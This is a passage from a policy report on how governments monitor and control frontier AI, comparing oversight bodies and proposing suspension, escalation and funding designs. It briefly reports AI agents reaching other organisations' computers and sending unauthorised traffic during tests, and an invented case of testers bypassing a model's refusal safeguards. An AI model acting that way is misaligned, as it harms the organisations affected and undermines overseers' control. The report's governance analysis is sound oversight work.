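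*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, who calls the Act "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. This creates the doubt, because withdrawing or recalling a product makes sense only after that moment. An unreleased model that breaks into a real company's computers causes harm without having become a product in the usual sense.

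The Commission could argue that a developer can hardly assess a model's risks properly if it begins on the day of release. The people who described the planned investigations to Bloomberg suggested a narrower argument, that the breaches might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument could succeed even if the Act does not let the Commission recall an unreleased model. Any fine could be challenged in the EU's courts, which may take years to decide how far the Act reaches.

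Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out another weakness. A developer facing a recall can reply that it has already fixed the problem or replaced the model. He suggests that regulators look at the commitments in the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Signatories promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when risks become unacceptable. Pandit also thinks regulators could require limits on a model's internet access until its developer solves the safety problem. These measures would address how a company runs its tests, so they would still matter after it replaced the model.

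The period before release matters most for a body meant to prevent harm. If the lawyers are right, the EU's powers are weakest during that period, when developers could most easily change their models, and strongest once customers are already using them.

### Two panels that report to governments

The *International AI Safety Report* began at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared summary of the science on advanced AI and its risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI provides the secretariat. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD could nominate representatives to an advisory panel. The representatives comment on drafts, but Bengio and the other writers decide what the report contains.

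The International AI Safety Report contains no original tests and recommends no policies. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the first full report, by 96 experts, in January 2025. The field was moving too quickly for a yearly publication, so the team added two short updates in October and November 2025. The second full report followed in February 2026. Even an update every few months can miss an important change when cyber abilities grow as fast as AISI found.

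The international report's clearest link to legislation is in California, but even that link is weak. In June 2025 an expert group convened by the state's governor cited the report in its advice on frontier AI. In September California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the law's opening findings refer to the group's work. But legislators evidently wanted a law anyway. They had already passed a stricter AI bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed before the first full international report existed.

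Some of the report's influence may also come through its chair, Bengio, who led one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice. If a clause in the code resembles a passage in the report, the drafters may have taken it from the report, or Bengio may have made the same argument in both. To find out which, researchers would have to look beyond citations, for example at drafts and meeting notes.

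The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and more ambitious. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. This is meant to give poorer countries a say in judging a technology that a few rich countries are building, and it should make the panel more legitimate to the poorer ones.

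The panel must produce one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. Its co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The General Assembly arranged for the reports to go to a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel is not allowed to cover military uses of AI, which include some of the most dangerous.

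In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel may therefore have less legitimacy in the United States, where most of the leading developers work, than almost anywhere else. No one seems to have traced a government decision to the panel, though it has had less than a year to affect one.

### Powers, capacity and someone to act

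The table uses the same grades as the earlier case histories. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Body | Legal basis | Money or staff | Access to models | Publication | Best-documented effect | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CAISSI** | Part of the Commerce Department; a bill would put it into law | $10 million a year | Voluntary | Stopped publishing evaluations by August 2026 | OpenAI's repairs to ChatGPT Agent | Moderate |
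| **EU AI Office** | AI Act; powers from 2 August 2026 | 36 people in the evaluation unit | Can compel it, though perhaps not during research | No model evaluation published under the new powers | Developers' answers and an incident report | Strong for the answers, weak for the incident report |
| **International AI Safety Report** | Agreement at the 2023 summit | – | None of its own | Yearly, with updates | California's law of 2025 | Weak |
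| **UN panel** | General Assembly resolution | 40 part-time experts | None of its own | Yearly | None known | – |

The EU's experience suggests that the legal power to demand answers is of limited use to an office that cannot check them. A developer can supply a thousand pages on how it contains its models, but the AI Office needs people who can attack the containment to learn whether it works. AISI has no right to see a model, yet it has tested several before release, partly because developers value its expertise. In Europe, developers' first voluntary documents were not good enough. The comparison is not entirely fair to the EU, because AISI offers developers free testing and cannot punish them, so they have less reason to be guarded with it. The AI Office also had only four months to use its powers, whereas AISI had been testing models for about three years.

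CAISSI lacks both money and independence, and these problems are harder to separate. A larger budget would let it test more models, even if its findings went only to the White House. Those findings might have a great effect, since the president's staff can pressure companies or restrict exports within days. But the same staff would have a reason to suppress any finding that counted against the policy of voluntary self-policing, and a more capable centre would probably make more such findings. If CAISSI resumed publication and released unwelcome results about American models, that would be good evidence against the critics.

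The international reports may have more credibility than the US centre or the EU AI Office, because so many experts from different countries contribute to them. But nobody is responsible for acting on them. When a report warns that safeguards are inadequate, each government can reasonably expect another to respond, especially since most governments have no leading developers to regulate. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment for a similar reason. By contrast, a particular minister must respond when the Climate Change Committee reports on Britain's emissions.

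This may not be a failure by the panels' own standards, since their mandates are to increase knowledge. Their findings could also reach someone with power through another body. For instance, the EU's scientific panel could use evidence from the *International AI Safety Report* in a qualified alert about a particular model. The AI Office would then have a specific warning and the legal means to test it, though the Commission would not have to act.

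## Designing an AI monitoring body that can change decisions

No existing body seems to combine AISI's technical skill, the EU's legal powers and a rule requiring someone to act on its findings. Several people have proposed bodies that would. A proposal is weaker evidence than a track record because it describes only what its writers expect to happen, and some of those writers would gain if governments adopted their ideas. Proposals deserve more weight when an older institution has already tried something similar.

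### Proposals for new bodies

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should build their own teams to measure AI systems continuously. They expected these teams to measure what policymakers needed and to advise other departments, and suggested starting with small pilots, much as POST did with Parliament. They predicted that if governments did nothing, officials would know less and less compared with companies, lawmakers would react in a hurry, and industry would pay for measurement schemes that suited it.

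The last prediction looks fairly good. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic then set up an evaluation practice with the consultancy Accenture. But by then Britain had built roughly the team that Whittlestone and Clark wanted, so the years since 2021 don't clearly show what happens without one.

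AISI's most reliable effect, the repairs that developers make before release, depends on privileged access to companies' information. This counts against one limit in Whittlestone and Clark's proposal, that governments should see only what an ordinary customer could see.

Newer proposals rely more on private evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Kalkar and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities could try another ratings agency. Assigning auditors would prevent developers that join from shopping around in the same way, but a developer expecting a bad result could stay out.

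American legislators also favour private evaluators. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would require evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department to assess the largest developers every six months. Anthropic circulated a looser draft bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would have let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the developers they assessed, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

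*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that someone outside each developer should have the power to stop certain actions. It reviews fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervision, and finds that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. It therefore recommends that developers start by publishing who can halt a release. This advice is sensible, but the review covers only mechanisms that survived, so it cannot show how many single rules failed.

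*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for judging whether an evaluator can choose what to test, run the tests, publish the results and carry on without anyone else's approval. The paper applies it to twelve African projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. Kenya's institute designed tasks for one exercise, but there is no record of it running the models. AISI led tests in the same exercise but also fails part of the framework, because developers can end its access.

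*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores what governments' policies provide on paper, including whether the responsible institutions have the means to carry them out. It does not measure enforcement or results. This omission matters because Wales and Northern Ireland both receive the Climate Change Committee's advice but have acted on very different shares of it.

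### Whom the body serves and who can dismiss its head

A body that serves ministers can quickly reach people with the power to act, as AISI did with its letter to the prime minister. Legislators can seldom do much within a fortnight. But they belong to rival parties, which, if Bimber is right, gives their adviser a reason to stay neutral. They also have their own reasons to ask why a minister ignored a warning.

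The body could send each serious finding to the responsible minister and a small cross-party committee at the same time, in confidence if necessary. The minister would then find it harder to suppress an unwelcome result. This would make leaks more likely, and committee members could do little with a confidential finding except question the minister in private. It would still be better than the US arrangement, in which Congress funds CAISI but does not see its findings.

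Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to serve a much wider group, including the hospitals, employers and public agencies that use AI. An organisation that buys an AI tool rarely has the developer's data, so it can't easily test the tool itself. The researchers also think that concentrating on catastrophes lets developers decide which questions matter, while more common harms go unexamined. The criticism is fair, but a unit the size of the EU's could not examine every use of every model. Existing regulators of medicine or employment could use the monitoring body's methods to examine AI in their own fields.

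The head of the body needs some protection from the people who receive the findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". A minister who can dismiss the head at will can quickly remove one whose findings are unwelcome. The US government quickly removed a director of CAISSI, though nobody has shown that a finding was the reason. A long fixed term, like that of GAO's head, makes such pressure less effective. Sharing the appointment between the government and the legislature would also help, but disagreement can leave the post empty or with only an acting head.

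In the United States, a fixed term may offer less protection than it once did. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court rulings, including one on the president's power to dismiss members of a regulatory commission, will erode the independence of federal agencies. It gives this as one reason for using private auditors under public supervision. Congress could instead put the testers in the legislative branch, alongside GAO, where the president has less control. They could then report freely but probably couldn't give companies orders.

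### Protecting the budget and the staff

An annual grant keeps a body accountable to elected politicians but also lets them close it in a single budget, as Congress did with OTA. Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory levy on developers, paid into a fund that developers do not control. American companies already pay such a levy to fund the board that oversees their auditors. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products.

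The levy could be small. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. A 0.1% levy on those agreements would raise up to $517 million, more than six times AISI's yearly budget, although the payments stretch over several years. Legislators could still repeal the levy, but doing so would save taxpayers nothing, so it would be a poor target for a symbolic cut.

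Voluntary funds are easier to start. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board that reviews its decisions on users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta for top-ups. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on detecting a loss of control over AI from public information, recommends money from foundations with no ties to AI companies, but warns that foundations close to governments bring other pressures. A monitoring body could use voluntary funds for a pilot, though depending on them for decades would be risky.

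A government can also protect the body's methods in case its protections for the body itself fail. Rost points out that AISI's free testing software would survive changes at the institute. Others could use it to carry on some of the work, though they would lack AISI's access to unreleased models and its contacts in government.

Paying testers civil service salaries saves money but makes it harder to compete with developers for staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that could recruit from the same pool as industry while staying independent of commercial interests. AISI has attracted good people on lower pay, but its chief scientist has since left.

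Strict conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool of candidates further. Kalkar and colleagues would bar anyone from assessing a company in which they or a close relative own shares. They would also stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess, a rule similar to American law on financial auditors. These rules seem worth the loss of some candidates. Many evaluators and developers also know one another and have similar ideas about which risks matter. Conflict-of-interest rules would not fix this subtler problem, and hiring people from aviation safety or forensic science would help more.

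### Access, speed and publication

Voluntary access encourages developers to be candid, and a legal right of access prevents them from withdrawing when a test becomes inconvenient. Not all developers oppose compulsory testing. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory tests of the most powerful models before release. OpenAI's support is only modest evidence that compulsory testing would work smoothly, because an established company may benefit from rules that smaller rivals find costly.

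A right to see the model is also not enough if the developer can argue about every file. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators write down in advance what they will test and what they need. If the developer objected, it would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would decide. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. If the rules treated such a report as a failure to pass, a developer would gain nothing by withholding information. Each finding should apply only to the version tested, since an update may change the result.

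Trump's order of 2 June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, Tom's Hardware reports. A longer period gives testers time to look for rarer failures, but developers are more likely to refuse it.

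Yearly or twice-yearly audits have the opposite problem. They give auditors time to examine a company's habits as well as its products, but they would miss most releases. Anthropic's Mythos line had new versions in April, June and September 2026. A company releasing a model every ten weeks would put out five between annual audits.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each model took to build and how long outsiders took to check it. A widening gap between the two would show that checks were falling behind, though the length of a check does not measure its quality. Even people with full access can be slow to understand a problem. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

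The body must also decide how far to go beyond reporting its measurements. The Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress* recommends offering options without choosing among them, as OTA did. That approach suits a two-year study of farming policy better than a warning about an AI release next week, because in an emergency a list of options may only prolong the debate.

A third possibility is to report whether a model has crossed a limit that politicians set beforehand. The Congressional Budget Office gets much of its influence this way, and the body would not have to decide what risk society should accept. Developers may train models to score just below the limit, but the body could reduce this risk by keeping some test questions secret. Ministers may also move the limit, which the body could discourage by publishing every change.

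Keeping the limit itself secret is harder to justify. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models the framework covers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that this lets the government widen or narrow its review without telling the public.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest a compromise between keeping findings secret and publishing them in full. The developer and the overseer would get the full report, and the public would get a short statement of the test's scope, result and limits. The statement should come out on a date fixed before the test begins, to avoid delays like the one caused by OTA's long negotiation with the Pentagon over missile defence.

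### What a finding makes others do

A duty to answer in writing is the weakest useful duty, and it works poorly when the answer has no consequences for whoever gives it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an escalation process with a time limit at each step. A concern would go to a named senior person at the developer, then to its board, then to an independent body that could stop any action on a short published list. The list would include starting a very large training run, releasing a highly capable model and letting agents work outside a closed test environment.

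Weaker enforcement steps work only if people expect the strongest one to be used when needed. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023. A monitoring body could reduce this risk by making the first suspension follow automatically from a finding, so that it doesn't depend on an official being willing to start one.

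Events in June 2026 show the danger of a power with too few rules. On 12 June, the US commerce secretary sent Anthropic a letter barring foreigners from two of its models (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that night (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026), so outsiders could not check its reasons.

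Anthropic's draft bill, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), would make such orders much harder to obtain. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge. The risk would have to be of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A judge would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but requiring an imminent catastrophe would probably rule out action on early warnings, the kind a testing body is best placed to give.

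The table lists the options that the record favours, on balance, and how people could tell early that each was failing.

| Design choice | Strength of the evidence | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Findings go to a minister and a cross-party committee together** | Moderate, from theory and CAISSI's silence | Legislators first hear of findings from journalists |
| **The head has a long fixed term** | Moderate, from GAO, but US courts may weaken it | A run of acting heads |
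| **Developers pay a compulsory levy** | Moderate in auditing and drug review, untried for AI | Developers lobby to cut the levy after a bad result |
| **Higher pay and strict conflict rules** | Weak, mostly by analogy | Testers leave for companies they have just tested |
| **A legal right of access** | Moderate, from AISI's interrupted access | More findings of "too little evidence" |
| **Tests before each major release** | Strong that late advice fails, weak on how long tests need | Findings arrive after release |
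| **Results against a limit set beforehand** | Moderate, from budget rules | Scores cluster just below the limit |
| **A public statement on a fixed date** | Moderate, from OTA and CAISSI | The only bad results in public concern foreign models |
| **Steps that lead to a suspension** | Weak for AI, moderate elsewhere | Ministers override findings routinely |

### Whether the tester should also regulate

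A single body that both tested AI models and regulated them could order a change on the same day as a test. Its decision-makers would have direct access to the testers, and nobody could blame another agency for a delay. Bank supervisors and the EU's AI Office do both jobs. A regulator with no technical staff may also come to depend on the companies it regulates. American regulators let Boeing do some of the checks on its own 737 MAX, and two crashes then killed 346 people.

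One reason to separate testing from regulation is that a regulator's testers may find that a model it has already approved is dangerous. That would mean their employer made a mistake. The testers may be honest about it, but their managers have a reason to wait for more evidence. A separate tester can criticise the regulator as well as the developer, as the NTSB criticises the Transportation Department. Developers might also be more candid with scientists who cannot fine them.

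Kalkar and colleagues argue that a body that licenses private evaluators should not do evaluations itself, because licensing its own competitors would be a conflict of interest. A regulator that tests models but does not license evaluators would not have this conflict. Their argument suggests a third arrangement, in which a public tester spot-checks private ones and a regulator acts on the results of both.

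When the tester and the regulator are separate bodies, the regulator may ignore the tester or spend weeks repeating its work. Governments can shorten the handover with deadlines and an automatic suspension, but they have no similar remedy for a regulator's reluctance to expose its own mistakes. This favours two bodies, at least in countries with enough experts to staff them. A small country might do better with one body whose chief tester can publish findings without the regulator's consent. There is little evidence for either arrangement, because no country has tried both on frontier AI and the AI Office's powers are only four months old.

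The legislature's own advisers should probably stay out of both. Legislators already trust offices such as POST and GAO's science unit as neutral advisers. If such an office ran the tests, a finding that could stop a release worth billions would draw it into a dispute, and it would lose the independence it needs to question the testing. The advisers could instead explain the findings to members and audit a random sample of the tests each year. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) warns that new institutions are hard to change once governments have set them up, which is a reason to settle these boundaries at the start.

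### A dangerous finding two weeks before release

In this invented example, a developer plans to release a model on 15 March 2027. On 1 March, the monitoring body's testers find that the model can break into a simulated power company without help, and that they can get round the safeguards meant to make it refuse. The developer replies that real power companies have better defences than the simulation. It plans to release its next model on 24 May, ten weeks after this one.

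**A purely advisory body** reports to the developer and the minister on the same day. The developer has two weeks to block the trick the testers used, and it may well do so, as developers have after AISI's tests. But it can still release the model unchanged. If the body worked to POST's 13-week timetable, its report would appear on 31 May, a week after the next model. A study that took a year, OTA's minimum for a full assessment, would appear after five more models.

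**A body backed by a duty to respond** does better only if the deadline is short. The two months that British select committees allow would end on 1 May, the NTSB's 90 days on 30 May and GAO's 180 days on 28 August, all after the release. With a limit of five working days, the developer and the minister would have to answer by 8 March. The developer would have to say whether it would delay, add safeguards or go ahead, and why. The minister would have a week left before the release to persuade it or to use any other powers available.

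For example, a body whose finding suspends release starts a hold on 1 March. A second team has until 4 March to try to reproduce the result with its own tests. If it cannot, the hold ends and the developer loses no time. If it can, a review panel hears both sides and must decide by 29 March. If the panel clears the model, the developer releases it two weeks late. Otherwise, the hold continues until the developer shows that its safeguards work.

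The law would also have to specify what happens to the hold if the panel misses its deadline. Letting the hold lapse gives the developer a reason to stall, but keeping it in place means a timid panel can block a model by doing nothing. One option is to let the hold lapse unless the developer has withheld evidence.

| | Advisory | Duty to respond in five working days | Suspension pending review |
|---|---|---|---|
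| **1 March** | Developer and minister learn of the finding | Developer and minister learn of the finding | Hold begins |
| **8 March** | Nothing due | Both must answer | Panel is at work if the second test agrees |
| **15 March** | Release, unless the developer chooses to wait | Release, unless the developer waits or the minister can act | No release if the second test agrees |
| **29 March** | – | – | Panel's deadline |
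| **Time needed, as a share of the ten weeks between models** | Almost none | 10% | 40% |
| **Delay if the finding is wrong** | None required | None required | None or two weeks |

The 90-day review in the draft of Trump's order would last longer than the interval between models, and the 30-day window would take up about 43% of that interval.

A false alarm can be expensive. If a delay costs the developer and its customers $20 million a day, another invented figure, two weeks cost $280 million. On money alone, a suspension is worthwhile if

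chance that the finding is right × harm the delay would prevent > cost of the delay

The finding needs more than a 28% chance of being right if the harm is $1 billion, and more than 2.8% if it is $10 billion.

Even a good test may struggle to reach 28%, for the reason OTA gave about lie detectors. If 10 of every 200 models are dangerous, a test that catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of safe ones would flag 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so only 32% of its alarms would be right. If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 8 dangerous models and 2 safe ones would fail both. About 81% of the confirmed alarms would then be right, but requiring both tests would miss roughly one more dangerous model in every 200 models tested. A second team that used the first team's method would add much less, because it would probably repeat the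 first team's mistakes.

The calculation leaves out some of the harm a suspension could do. Companies that wanted to use the model to find flaws in their own networks would have to wait, and a few mistaken suspensions could turn both politicians and developers against the body. The benefit may also be smaller than estimated, since a two-week delay prevents little if a rival releases an equally capable model in the meantime. But a delay is more valuable before a developer publishes a model's weights, because publication can't be undone.

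A hold on release would also leave the model running inside the company. The agents that reached other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026 did so during tests. The body would therefore also need the power to restrict internal use, for example by cutting the model's internet access until the panel decides.
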